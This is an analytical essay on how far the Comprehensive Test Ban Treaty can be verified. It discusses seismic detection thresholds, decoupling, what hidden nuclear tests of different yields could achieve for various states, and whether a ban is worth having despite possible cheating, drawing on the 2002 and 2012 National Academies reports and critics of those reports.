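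The National Research Council's 2012 report lowered the estimate for those continents. It found that a cheat there would have to stay below 1 kt, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection at 10 percent or less. This assumes that properly calibrated regional stations are in use. The council also concluded that evasion was credible only below "a few kilotons worldwide", and below a few hundred tons at well-monitored places.

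The figure of "a few kilotons" is higher than the 1 or 2 kt given in 2002, but it covers the whole world, including regions with few stations nearby. The figure for the northern continents is more relevant to Russia and China, which the committee considered the states most capable of hiding a test. For those two countries, just under 1 kt is a reasonable cautious limit, and a few hundred tons is more realistic at their established test sites.

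### The 500-ton figure

In February 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that the IMS can detect tests of about 500 tons or more (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). That seems hard to reconcile with these estimates, as it is more than five times the 90 tons that the 2012 report gave for much of the northern hemisphere. The network has not shrunk in the meantime. It had 264 certified stations in early 2011 and 307 certified facilities, out of a planned 337, by February 2026.

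Most of the difference probably comes from what each number covers. The 2012 report put the worldwide 90 percent threshold at magnitude 3.8, which corresponds to 220 tons where seismic waves travel well and 560 tons where they travel poorly. A single worldwide figure has to allow for the places where waves travel poorly, and 500 tons is close to the 560-ton value.

Floyd may also have been describing a harder task than detection. A statement that the CTBTO (2026) published 11 days after the first instead described 500 tons as the level for "identifying events consistent with nuclear test explosions". Identification often needs a clearer signal than detection. For distant stations, the 2002 committee's rule of thumb was about half a magnitude more, or roughly three times the yield. Applying this rule to the 90 and 220 tons for Asia, Europe and North Africa gives about 280 and 700 tons, and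 Floyd's number falls between them. Floyd did not explain how the organization arrived at 500 tons, so both explanations are inferences.

In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament that the network registers extremely small events but cannot always establish what caused them. In June 2020, for instance, it recorded two events near China's Lop Nor test site that were far below 500 tons. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported that Floyd has also said the organization is "way less confident" below that level. He is describing confidence that declines as yield falls, but some news coverage has turned this into a hard floor. GPS Daily's *US says will match alleged Chinese low yield nuclear tests* says that the monitors can only observe explosions once they reach 500 tons.

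Multiplying the 500 tons by a decoupling factor makes that misreading worse. A factor of 20 to 40 gives a supposedly hideable yield of 10 to 20 kt, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. But where seismic waves travel well, a signal equivalent to 500 tons has a magnitude of about 4.15, which the network would almost certainly detect. The calculation also applies a factor meant for small explosions to yields where the measured effect is weaker. An estimate of what a cheat could hide should start from the yield that would probably escape detection in a particular place, then apply a factor realistic for the size of the explosion.

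### Gains in sensitivity

Detection has recently improved most at places where states have tested before. Explosions at nearly the same spot produce similar wave patterns, so analysts can use the recording of an old test as a template and search new data for a weaker copy, even one that background vibration would otherwise hide. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences committee described this as a specialized technique with few users, but thought it might become the preferred method in later decades.

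It now seems to be working as hoped. A 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that templates may let the IMS detect new explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites this estimate alongside Floyd's 500 tons. The two differ by a factor of about 100, but both can be right because Floyd's has to hold at sites where nobody has ever tested.

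Templates help less when a state tests at a new location, but more data would help there. The IMS continuously searches only the recordings from its primary stations, and uses the 120 auxiliary stations after it has detected something. The 2002 committee calculated that continuously searching the auxiliary recordings too would lower the threshold in Iran and some other places by roughly half a magnitude unit, which cuts the smallest detectable yield to about a third. Across Europe, Asia and North Africa, the threshold would fall by about a quarter of a unit, or a factor of about 1.8 in yield. Floyd said in 2026 that the technology to enhance the network exists, "albeit at a cost".

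### Where this step goes wrong

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, a study of the June 2020 recordings, points out that the detection threshold "is not uniform across the globe". Using one global figure for every country is therefore a mistake, though a common one. Russia's test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya is among the best monitored in the world. The National Research Council estimated that monitors could detect fully coupled explosions of 5 to 15 tons there with 90 percent confidence. A cheat that decoupled its tests would have to stay below about 40 to 250 tons to be reasonably safe from detection.

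At Lop Nor, the detection threshold was about 20 tons for a fully coupled explosion and 400 to 900 tons for one decoupled in hard rock. Dividing the decoupled yields by 2.5, as the committee did for Novaya Zemlya, gives roughly 160 to 360 tons as the largest yield a cheat could expect to hide.

Iran has a magnitude 4 earthquake about once a week, while North Korea has one only every few years. Analysts monitoring Iran therefore have many more natural events to rule out, and seismic waves travel less well there, but the frequent earthquakes also give them plenty of data for calibrating their instruments. Someone who applied the Novaya Zemlya figure to Iran would be far too confident of detecting a test. The global figure, if applied to Novaya Zemlya, would greatly exaggerate what Russia could hide there.

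A test too small for seismometers to detect could still be discovered by other means. The United States and its allies also have satellites, air-sampling aircraft and intercepted communications, and the National Research Council called it a common misconception that they would rely only on the IMS. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about apparent South African preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari desert, and the pressure that followed stopped further activity at the site. Seismometers could not have detected these preparations, because nothing had exploded. But US intelligence had missed them, so these other sources can also fail.

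Escaping radioactive gas could also reveal a test. The National Research Council estimated that off-site instruments might detect xenon from at least half of tests near 1 kt or larger, even if experienced testers conducted them. Leakage is hard to predict. Monitors found radioactive traces of North Korea's 2006 test, which was below 1 kt, but none from its larger 2009 test.

Intelligence from non-seismic sources can considerably raise the risk of getting caught. Suppose a cheat picks a yield with a 10 percent chance of seismic detection, and other intelligence has an independent 30 percent chance of exposing the test. The total risk is then 37 percent. The 30 percent is only an illustration, since governments keep their real capabilities secret. That secrecy makes it hard for a cheat to know whether it is safe, but it also keeps outsiders from checking claims about how good the intelligence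 is. A government that catches a violation may be unable to persuade others without revealing its sources.

On-site inspections could resolve some of these disputes. The National Research Council judged that inspectors would very probably find evidence of a test above about 100 tons, as long as seismologists had located the test well enough and the host country did not obstruct the inspectors. Even with the treaty in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve each inspection.

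None of these methods covers the whole range of yields. The 2012 committee found that remote instruments would probably not detect a well-contained hydronuclear test, and that even monitors at the site might struggle to tell it from an experiment the treaty allows. An analyst should assume that a capable state could hide any number of tests below about 1 ton from the seismic network.

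## Working out what hidden nuclear tests would gain

The gain from a hidden test is the difference between what a state could build with it and what it could build without it. An analyst therefore has to start with what the state can already do without further testing. The National Academies committees of 2002 and 2012 each tabulated what tests of different sizes could achieve. Both tables separate countries with long test experience or skilled designers from countries with little of either, because the two groups would learn different things from the same explosion.

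### What each size of test could achieve

The table below simplifies and combines the two, using the 2012 yield ranges for its rows. The 2002 committee divided the scale at different yields, so its judgement sometimes changes within a row. Each row adds to the rows above it, and experienced testers could also do everything listed for inexperienced ones. A safety test checks that a weapon would produce almost no nuclear yield if its chemical explosive went off by accident.

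| Yield | Concealment, 2002 report | Concealment, 2012 report | Testers with little experience | Experienced testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (legal experiments) | Not needed | Not needed | Simple, heavy, inefficient fission weapons | Limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Under 1 ton | Likely to escape detection | Likely to escape detection | Practice in weapons physics; safety tests, with difficulty | Safety tests; checks on some unboosted designs |
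| 1–100 tons | Likely to escape up to 10 tons; above that, possible in some circumstances | May escape, depending heavily on location | Safety tests; modest improvements to unboosted weapons | New weapons with yields well below 1 kt |
| 100 tons–1 kt | Possible in some circumstances | Detection likely, but less so with evasion | Better unboosted weapons | Proof tests of compact weapons up to 1 kt |
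| 1–10 kt | Unlikely above 1–2 kt | Unlikely | A start on boosted weapons; eventually some low-yield thermonuclear ones | Low-yield boosted and thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 10 kt | Unlikely up to 20 kt, impossible above | Impossible | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New kinds of boosted and thermonuclear weapons |

The National Research Council warned that any such table risks oversimplifying. The table's column on concealment does not describe a particular network or place. The two committees differed on some entries. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences thought that states with testing experience could partly develop the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon with tests of up to 1 or 2 kt. The 2012 table omits this but adds that such states could use tests below a kiloton to check their design codes, the computer programs that simulate a weapon.

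### Why the most powerful weapons need larger tests

Boosted and thermonuclear weapons give far more yield for their weight and for the nuclear material they use, so a state that masters them can put more destructive power on the same missiles. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council both concluded that no state could master them with tests small enough to hide. According to the National Research Council, Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests before they could deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they have already tested, and other states would need multi-kiloton tests to have confidence in a modern thermonuclear weapon. The National Academy of Sciences had earlier judged that an inexperienced state would need repeated tests well above a kiloton just to get the benefits of boosting.

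A small test is a poor substitute for a full-yield one because the second stage of a thermonuclear weapon depends on the first stage working at full yield, and a test that stops at 1 kt does not show that it will. The 2002 committee added that states with fully tested first stages would have little reason to replace them with partly tested ones, because doing so would lower confidence in their weapons without making them more capable.

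In yield alone, what a cheating state could hide is not far below what it would need. The cautious limit for hidden tests in Russia and China is just under 1 kt, and a useful test might be 5 kt. But even with a decoupling factor of 20, the top of the range for yields above 1 kt, a 5 kt explosion would look like one of 250 tons. That is nearly three times the yield that distant stations detect 90% of the time where seismic waves travel well. The state would also have to hide several such tests.

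This reasoning depends on how much confidence a government wants in its weapons. The 2002 committee accepted that other countries might demand less confidence than the United States does, and a government willing to deploy a weapon that might fail needs fewer tests. The 2012 committee pointed out that a single test can be worth the risk. An established nuclear power might want to confirm that it has fixed a faulty warhead, and a newcomer might want to know that its first weapon works, as the United States did with the Trinity test of 1945. The committee thought inexperienced states were the most likely to decide that a single multi-kiloton test was worthwhile. Such a state would avoid the added risk of detection that comes with each further test, although even one test of that size would be difficult to hide.

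### Who could hide tests, and who would gain

The 2002 report's central observation is that the states best able to hide tests are Russia and China, which already have several types of tested weapons, so hidden tests could add little to the threat they pose. States with much more to gain are less able to hide tests and less able to learn from very small ones.

A state could gain technical knowledge from hidden tests, military capability, or both. The National Academy of Sciences wrote that experienced states would benefit most technically. A Russian designer would probably learn more from a 100-ton explosion than a North Korean one would. But the committee claims that this knowledge would add little to what Russia can already do with its weapons.

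An inexperienced state would face several obstacles to testing in secret. Muffling an explosion without leaking radioactive gas takes test experience, and making a device explode at a low yield takes considerable design skill. Without good instruments and data from earlier tests, a state would learn little from an explosion small enough to hide. The explosion could also be larger than planned. Rodgers and Bermudez report in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that a US safety test in 1957 unexpectedly produced 500 tons, even though the country had been testing for 12 years. A cautious state could raise the yield in small steps, but it would then need more tests, each using scarce nuclear material.

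The observation fits some countries better than others.

### Russia

The Soviet Union carried out 715 tests, and Russia inherited the designs and the data. The 2002 committee thought Russia might do some work on a new first stage with a hidden 1 kt test, if it could find a suitable place. Fitting that stage into a new weapon would then require tests far too large to hide, and the new weapon would perform much like those Russia already had.

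Even some maintenance work would need large tests. Russia was rebuilding its warheads every ten years, which was expensive, and its weapons organization probably wanted designs that lasted longer. The committee estimated that proving these designs would likely require tests with yields above 10 kt.

Russia could gain more at the lowest yields. According to the 2002 report, Russia could fully develop light battlefield weapons of up to 1 or 2 kt if it could hide the tests, and hydronuclear tests alone could make it reasonably confident in a 10-ton weapon. Some members of the Russian weapons establishment had publicly called for thousands of new weapons with yields of 10 to 100 tons.

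The two committees seem to disagree about whether Russia would need to cheat to get low-yield weapons. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences thought it would be hard to have confidence in the yield of such a weapon without testing. Ten years later the National Research Council wrote that Russia could "almost certainly" field new low-yield weapons based on past designs without new tests. If the later judgement is right, hidden tests would add little even for these weapons. *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2021) quotes a declassified CIA memorandum that offers some evidence for it. The memorandum reports Russian statements that the last warhead designed in the Soviet era had a total yield of only 300 tons, so Russia may have started with a suitable design.

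### China

China is a harder case because it had conducted 45 tests by 1996, about a sixteenth of the Soviet total, and so has less data. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, adds that the Chinese tests used poorer instruments, and argues that China therefore has strong incentives to collect more data. But the number of tests is only a rough guide. Britain also conducted 45 and keeps a modern arsenal, though its weapons laboratory works closely with the American ones.

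The 2002 committee concluded that China could not develop a new warhead with tests limited to 1 or 2 kt. It accepted that more testing might give China smaller and lighter warheads, making it easier to put several on one missile, but thought China could achieve part of this reduction in size and weight by improving the non-nuclear components. It also thought China could greatly enlarge its forces with the types it had already tested. China then had about 20 intercontinental missiles at fixed sites. Rombach reports that its arsenal has since grown from 300 to 600 warheads in a few years, and that projections for 2035 put it at about 1,500. This growth without any open tests supports the committee's view, unless hidden tests contributed, as American officials now allege.

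The argument about low-yield weapons is also weaker for China than for Russia. American officials believe China has never produced low-yield battlefield weapons, so it may have no tested design to adapt. Rodgers and Bermudez cite a 2025 Pentagon report that China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kt. An analyst quoted in OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) suggested that China might want such weapons for a limited war with the United States. Tests of a few hundred tons could be full-yield tests of such weapons. The 2012 committee admitted it was unclear how China might use hidden low-yield tests, so its conclusion about China has less support than its conclusion about Russia.

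### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fall between the two groups. The 2002 committee counted six claimed tests by each. Both have fission weapons, and the committee said hidden tests could make a "much greater relative improvement" in their weapons than a similar number would in China's or Russia's.

The National Academy of Sciences thought India, too, might conceal a decoupled explosion of up to perhaps 1 kt, because the country is large and has varied terrain. Radioactive gas would also take longer to drift across a border. Pakistan is much smaller, so its chances are worse. Either country could use hidden tests to check the safety of its weapons and, with difficulty, to proof-test weapons with yields up to 1 or 2 kt. Such tests would not be enough to develop boosted or thermonuclear weapons. Many experts doubted India's claim to have tested a true thermonuclear weapon, and the Academy's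 committee thought India could make essentially no progress toward stockpiling one without breaking a test ban.

India has something to gain from hidden tests and some ability to hide them, so the South Asian case can't be settled by the inverse relation between a country's ability to hide tests and what it would gain from them. The case depends instead on the limit to what hidden tests could achieve, since neither India nor Pakistan could get beyond improved fission weapons. That limit would reassure Washington more than a neighbor, because a somewhat lighter fission weapon is easier to deliver by short-range missile or military aircraft.

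### North Korea

North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear weapon when the 2002 committee wrote. The committee noted that the country has no suitable salt deposits, so it would have to muffle a test in hard rock, where radioactive gas was very likely to leak. Even if nothing leaked, a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion would produce a signal like that of an explosion of about 15 tons, which a reasonably strengthened monitoring network could readily detect and locate. North Korea might work toward a fission weapon of a few kilotons with smaller tests, but it would need more tests to reach the same confidence.

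North Korea later tested openly, so its tests are evidence of how many tests a state needs, but not of how well a newcomer could hide one. In 2012 the National Research Council wrote that India, Pakistan and "perhaps now North Korea" had developed a militarily significant capability, at least in their own regions, with only a few open tests. A state can evidently develop a regionally significant capability with fewer tests than the long programs of the Cold War would suggest.

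The 2002 assessment of North Korea is also out of date because the country had no test experience then and has since collected data from several explosions. A small hidden test would be worth more to North Korea now than in 2002, because its designers could compare the result with earlier ones. An analyst should therefore move it from the group with no experience to somewhere nearer India and Pakistan.

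### What the committees concede

Neither committee claimed that hidden tests would be useless, and their largest concession concerns low-yield weapons. Opponents of the treaty go further. The Federation of American Scientists' *CTBT ratification and fact-twisting arguments* quotes their argument that tests of hundreds of tons could also advance weapons designed for special effects, such as extra radiation or an electromagnetic pulse. The 2012 table puts advanced pulse weapons above 10 kt, and the committee judged that turning the advanced concepts the United States had studied into weapons would require several multi-kiloton tests. But according to the CIA memorandum, Soviet designers had tailored their 300-ton warhead for high-energy X-rays, so at least one special-effect weapon can have a total yield of a few hundred tons. The Soviet Union had already conducted hundreds of tests, however,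 so the warhead does not show that a newcomer could develop one by testing only at that level.

Hidden tests could also help a state keep its existing weapons safe and reliable. Inexperienced states could use them to prepare for a later program of open tests, which might save time if the ban collapsed. A table of immediate achievements does not capture this benefit.

The simplest nuclear weapons don't need testing. The United States used an untested type of bomb on Hiroshima in 1945, and South Africa later built six weapons without a nuclear test. The National Research Council concluded that even a country with a modest industrial base and no test experience could confidently build an unboosted fission weapon if it had enough nuclear material. The Council considered getting that material at least as great a barrier as a test ban.

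This limits what any test ban can achieve, but it also lowers the gain from cheating. If a state could build a weapon without testing, a hidden test would gain it only the improvements that testing allows, chiefly in weight and efficiency. Weight matters in practice. A witness told the U.S. Senate that the Hiroshima bomb was so bulky that the crew had to load it into the aircraft from a hole in the ground. A state planning to deliver a weapon by ship or truck would not need to make it lighter, and so would have less reason to test.

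### The value of hydronuclear tests

Hydronuclear tests are the easiest to hide, so even a modest benefit from them would matter. During the 1958–61 moratorium, US laboratories conducted 46 to solve safety problems in weapons already in production. The Soviet Union reported about 90, which it used both for safety and to study how nuclear materials behave under extreme pressure. According to the National Research Council, such tests seem to have been much more integral to weapons development in the Soviet Union than in the United States.

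The 2012 committee could not identify any significant advantage for a state that tested below 1 ton. It thought such tests might help Russia maintain or modernize its weapons but were unlikely to lead to new strategic capabilities. The heads of the American laboratories told the committee that even if hydronuclear tests were allowed, they would rather spend the money on simulation and other experiments.

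Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, disagrees in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*. Schneider quotes John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, as saying that tests below 1 ton could give high confidence in how weapons perform "at low yield". Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, also said that established nuclear powers could use such tests to improve reliability. Both statements are compatible with the committees' tables, which already list checking some unboosted designs and fixing some problems as possible for experienced states at this level. Neither statement shows that a state could use such tests to develop a boosted or thermonuclear weapon. Frankel and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, likewise found that states did not seem able to exploit the disputed meaning of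 "zero yield" for military advantage.

### The importance of 500 tons

The strongest evidence for the value of small tests comes from a report that supported a total ban. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, examined whether small tests would help the United States to maintain its arsenal. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, reached different conclusions for different yields:

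- Hydronuclear tests could at best confirm safety, because the device needs such drastic changes for the test that it no longer behaves like the real weapon. JASON had heard no persuasive case for using them to detect small changes in performance.
- Tests of up to 100 tons would show part of what happens before boosting, but would be a "partial and possibly misleading" guide to performance.
- Tests of up to about 500 tons would show the start of boosting. Scientists could then extrapolate, with some confidence, to the full yield of an identical first stage.
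- Solving a really serious problem might require tests above about 10 kt.

The third finding casts doubt on the claim that any test a cheat could hide would be of little use. A 500-ton test is below the cautious limit of just under 1 kt for Russia and China, although it may be too large to hide at their established test sites. The benefits of a test also seem to increase sharply somewhere between 100 and 500 tons, but the 2012 table groups 100 tons to 1 kt into one range and omits the start of boosting.

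Schneider uses this finding to argue that tests of hundreds of tons have "great value" compared with no tests at all. Schneider also notes that the US Defense Department favored a 500-ton limit in 1993, and that the weapons laboratories asked for a limit somewhat below 1 kt in 1995. Paul Robinson, a former head of the Sandia laboratory, said the laboratories wanted to know whether the first stages of multi-stage weapons worked. The laboratories had an interest in continued testing, but their request is good evidence that experts saw technical value in it.

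JASON's finding is not enough to support Schneider's suggestion that a state could develop new advanced thermonuclear weapons this way. The finding concerned American first stages whose designs scientists already understood from more than 1,000 tests, and the extrapolation applied to an identical device. The benefit to reliability also depended on testing the rebuilt weapons year after year, so a state that cheated would have to hide a long series of tests.

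JASON is also not a fully independent check on the National Academies, because Richard Garwin worked on all three studies. Critics have put more weight on JASON's caveats than on its conclusion. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* stressed JASON's admission that tests below a kiloton could add to long-term confidence. But JASON ranked such tests below the maintenance program and simple measures to give existing weapons a larger margin for error.

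### Whether simulation makes a small test more valuable

Computers have become much faster since these reports appeared. The National Academy of Sciences noted in 2002 that American scientists had designed much of the US arsenal on machines that performed about ten million operations a second. El Capitan, the American weapons program's leading supercomputer, can perform at least 10^18 operations a second, or 100 billion times as many. The added computing power could make small tests either more or less valuable.

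A small test is more valuable if designers can use its results to correct a simulation that they then apply to many other cases. JASON thought even a few years of 500-ton tests could make the codes that describe boosting more reliable. The 2012 committee found that nuclear powers could use hidden low-yield tests to partly validate their codes. Rombach argues that China could use data from a test of a few hundred tons to validate simulations and develop new battlefield warheads.

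One more small test adds little, however, if designers have already checked their simulations thoroughly against earlier tests. The National Research Council found in 2012 that the tools for maintaining American weapons without testing were better than the 2002 committee had expected. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Vision 2030* expects simulation to reduce the need for physical testing further, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ASC Newsletter* cites the El Capitan supercomputer as an example of a vast American lead over adversaries. Both laboratories have an interest in promoting their computers, and neither publication estimates how much a Chinese designer could learn from a small test.

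Frankel and colleagues report doubts about relying on simulation. Some former weapon designers argue that repairs and replacement parts have made today's warheads too different from the ones the United States tested. Past tests also produced effects that no calculation had predicted, including the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion in 1962. But that explosion was 1,400 kt, so such surprises are an argument for large tests more than for ones small enough to hide.

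The value of a small test probably depends on how much data a state already has. The United States, with more than 1,000 past tests, would learn little from another, and the same is true of Russia. China has strong incentives to improve its simulation codes but fewer past tests to check them against, so better simulation has probably raised the value of a small test most for China. A test would be more valuable still if China had obtained foreign codes. The National Institute for Public Policy cites a congressional committee's report that China may have acquired American codes, and argues that it could have combined them with hidden tests to improve its weapons. The 2012 committee explicitly excluded espionage and transfers from its analysis, although its predecessor had recognized that outside help could reduce the number of tests a state needs.

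This does not show that simulation can replace multi-kiloton tests for a new strategic design. A 300-ton explosion can correct the part of a simulation that covers a weapon's early stages, but it gives no direct data on the later ones. The value of such a test has probably risen most for low-yield weapons, where a hidden test can come close to the full yield, and for small changes to designs a state has already tested.

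## Comparing cheating under a ban with having no ban

Even if a state can gain something from a secret test, a ban may still be better than no ban. The National Academy of Sciences committee therefore compared three situations in its 2002 report: no treaty, a treaty that every party strictly obeys, and a treaty under which some states conduct tests too small for monitors to detect.

In each situation the committee looked for direct and indirect effects on American security. The tester's own weapons may directly change a military balance or limit what the United States can do. Other states' reactions could also affect American security indirectly. A neighbor might begin its own tests, acquire nuclear weapons or build up conventional forces to offset the tester's weapons.

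Most of the indirect effects involve the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Its members recognize the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and all the others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to work toward ending the nuclear arms race, and many of the other members see a test ban as a sign of whether the five are sincere.

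| Situation | Direct effects | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | The five powers, India and Pakistan can test openly. India and Pakistan could master boosted and thermonuclear weapons. | The NPT might break down, and many more states might test and arm. |
| Treaty strictly kept | Newcomers can build only simple fission weapons, unless another state gives them a better design. | There are no tests to react to, and states share a strong norm against new nuclear arsenals. |
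| Treaty with hidden tests | Russia and China add little to the threat they already pose. Other states stay below boosted weapons. | A test that nobody notices provokes nobody. One that others detect or suspect could damage the NPT. |

### The world without a treaty

The committee thought every country free to test, including the United States, would have some reason to do so. The United States might want to make its weapons safer or check repairs. But it had already tested more than anyone else, so other countries would probably make more relative progress with each new test, and open testing would tend to narrow the American lead.

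Even in this case, the committee did not expect unrestrained Russian testing to harm American security directly, because Russian weapons were already so mature. It worried more about other countries testing or acquiring nuclear weapons. If India resumed testing, Pakistan would very probably do the same, and China might too. Testing by the nuclear powers could also weaken the NPT until countries such as North Korea, Iraq and Iran tested, and Japan, South Korea and others might then build nuclear weapons. Some states might want advanced weapons only for prestige.

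Most of the harm in the no-treaty case therefore depends on a political forecast, which the committee qualified by saying that most states would probably stay in the NPT even without a test ban.

The committee also considered the possibility that secret Russian or Chinese tests to keep old warheads reliable might threaten the United States less than the alternatives. A government that lost confidence in its warheads might build more of them, or leave the treaty and test openly.

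### The two verdicts of 2002

The National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that hidden testing would remove "very little" of the benefit of a strictly observed ban. It also concluded that the worst case without a treaty, in which many more adversaries have sophisticated weapons, would be far more dangerous than the worst case of cheating under one.

The share of a ban's benefit lost to hidden tests depends on how bad the world would be without a treaty. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a strictly kept ban is worth 100 points to American security, a ban with hidden tests 96, and no treaty 20. The ban's benefit is then 80 points, and hidden tests remove 4 of them, or 5 percent. If having no treaty were worth 90 points, the benefit would be only 10 points, and the same 4-point loss would be 40 percent of it.

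Comparing worst cases also ignores how likely they are. The worst case without a treaty would happen only if the nuclear powers resumed testing, the NPT weakened, more states tested repeatedly, and their neighbors armed. If each step had a 50 percent chance once the previous steps had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. A 6 percent chance of something that bad could still outweigh a likelier but much smaller harm. But the committee did not estimate the chances, so it showed which worst case is worse, not which policy has the better expected result.

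The comparison also has to be as pessimistic about having no ban as it is about having one. The committee's worst case under a treaty included only cheating that monitors could miss. A more pessimistic case might also assume that American warheads were deteriorating. The committee left this out because it judged that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing.

### The premise about American weapons

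Much of the comparison depends on that judgement. According to the 2002 report, cheating to keep an arsenal reliable would directly threaten the United States only if it could not keep its own weapons reliable without testing.

| | The United States can maintain its weapons without testing | The United States cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia can maintain its weapons without testing** | Neither side needs to cheat. | The United States falls behind even if nobody cheats. |
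| **Russia needs hidden tests to maintain its weapons** | Cheating keeps Russia where it was. | Cheating gives Russia an advantage. |

If the premise were false, the United States could lose ground even under a ban that every state obeyed, and better seismometers would not help. The premise must therefore be true for any test ban to be acceptable.

The committee explained in its executive summary, which the Arms Control Association reprinted, that most American tests had served to develop new designs. The laboratories conducted at most one "stockpile confidence" test a year, and all but two of these used newly produced weapons, so they revealed little about aging. Technicians looked for defects by examining weapons withdrawn at random. They expected most aging problems in the non-nuclear parts, which engineers can test fully under a ban, and factories could remake worn nuclear parts to the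 original specifications. The committee thought that confidence in the arsenal had a better technical basis in 2002 than when testing stopped in 1992. It also thought that the United States would have to accept much lower confidence in any new nuclear designs it certified this way.

In 2012 the National Research Council reaffirmed the judgement, provided that the program had enough resources and a national commitment. New studies had also found that the plutonium cores of American weapons last at least 85 to 100 years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' summary of the council's report.

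Critics attacked the premise before either report appeared. In a 1999 statement reproduced by International Information Programs, a US government information service, the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that a permanent halt to testing would prevent safety improvements. That claim was too broad, and even Bailey and Scheber (2011), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a critical study for the National Institute for Public Policy, accept that engineers can add some safety and security features without making weapons less reliable. They argue that more extensive changes, especially to missile warheads, would be hard to trust without a test.

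Bailey and Scheber also point to the 1958–61 testing moratorium, when staff lost skills and serious faults in American weapons went undetected until testing resumed. The precedent is a fair but limited warning, because scientists then had far weaker tools for inspecting and simulating weapons.

The critics have a stronger case about money. Both committees made their judgement conditional on adequate resources. *America's Strategic Posture*, the Strategic Posture Commission's bipartisan 2009 report to Congress, found that the maintenance program had some remarkable achievements but that recent funding had been inadequate. The premise is therefore partly a forecast about budgets, which physicists are no better able to make than anyone else.

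### What changed in the 2012 wording

The National Research Council judged hidden tests by the response they would require from the United States, and found them "unlikely to require the United States to return to nuclear-explosion testing". The United States already has weapons that match or exceed anything a cheat might develop through such tests, or could produce them from its own test record. It could therefore respond as effectively with the treaty in force as without it.

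Hidden tests could still have an effect even if this finding is correct, and the National Research Council called the threats from regional and battlefield weapons "of great concern". If hidden tests gave Russia a new 500-ton battlefield weapon, Poland would be in more danger and NATO might have to spend a great deal in response. The finding would still be correct as long as the United States could respond without testing.

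The new wording resembles Nitze's standard, under which the United States must be able to respond in time and deny the violator the benefit of cheating. But it is weaker, because Russia could still gain something from its weapon even if the United States had a similar one. It also suits only a country with a long test record. India has conducted only a handful of tests, so it could not assume that its past data would let it match whatever China developed.

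The committee described when its finding might not hold. The United States would most plausibly need to test again if it needed a type of weapon it had never tested to respond to a rival's activities. It could then withdraw from the treaty by invoking its supreme national interests. Before its activities created that need, the rival would probably have had to conduct several multi-kiloton tests, which monitors would probably have detected.

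The National Research Council did, however, expect new strategic threats from Russia, China and newer nuclear states if countries returned to full-yield testing. It said that whether the United States would then have to test depended on complex technical and political factors.

### The Senate debate and its critics

Most objections to this reasoning predate the reports. In October 1999, the Senate scheduled only 14 hours of general debate on the CTBT. Richard Lugar, a Republican with a strong record of supporting arms control, called this "abrupt and truncated" in *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (1999). His opposition further reduced the treaty's already slim chances. Arlen Specter, a Republican who supported the treaty, told the Senate that it was the most important treaty question since Versailles, according to the Congressional Record. The vote was 48 for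 and 51 against, with one senator voting present.

The objections address two claims. The first is the technical claim that a test small enough to hide cannot gain a state enough to change the strategic balance. The second is a policy inference from the first, that a ban is worth having even if some states cheat. An objection may defeat the inference without challenging the technical claim.

### When only one side complies

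Bailey and Scheber argue that the United States would hold itself to zero yield while others tested in secret. They add that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so other governments might decide that small ones are allowed. Opponents of ratification on the Strategic Posture Commission thought that such governments could conduct tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

The legal part of this objection is weak. The National Research Council cites a 2011 State Department review of public statements by the five recognized nuclear powers. The review concluded that, by the end of the negotiations, all the parties understood the treaty to ban any nuclear yield. A government that tested at hundreds of tons would therefore break the treaty. But a shared understanding does not prevent cheating, and the Strategic Posture Commission wanted the five powers to agree on a precise list of what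 is banned.

If the United States can keep its weapons reliable without testing, as the stockpile premise holds, Russia gains no lead by testing to maintain its own. The argument about skills is harder to dismiss. Bailey and Scheber warn that Russia's next generation of designers would have testing experience that America's would lack. They say scientists who never test can draw wrong conclusions that only a nuclear war would expose. The 2002 committee said that design work, simulation and the study of old test data could preserve expertise. This is plausible but difficult to check, because a test is the most direct way to find out whether a designer's judgement is sound.

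Bailey and Scheber quote a broader version of the argument that Henry Kissinger made in 1999. He thought the West had won the Cold War partly by increasing its technological lead, and feared that a ban would help other countries catch up. But without a ban, those countries could test openly at far higher yields than they could hide under one, and the 2002 committee expected them to learn more from each test than the United States would. Ending the ban would remove the problem of unequal compliance, but it would also let rivals gain much more from testing.

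The objection therefore affects the technical claim only to the extent that American weapons or skills would decline. If they would, the policy inference is doubtful too.

### Allies and low-yield weapons

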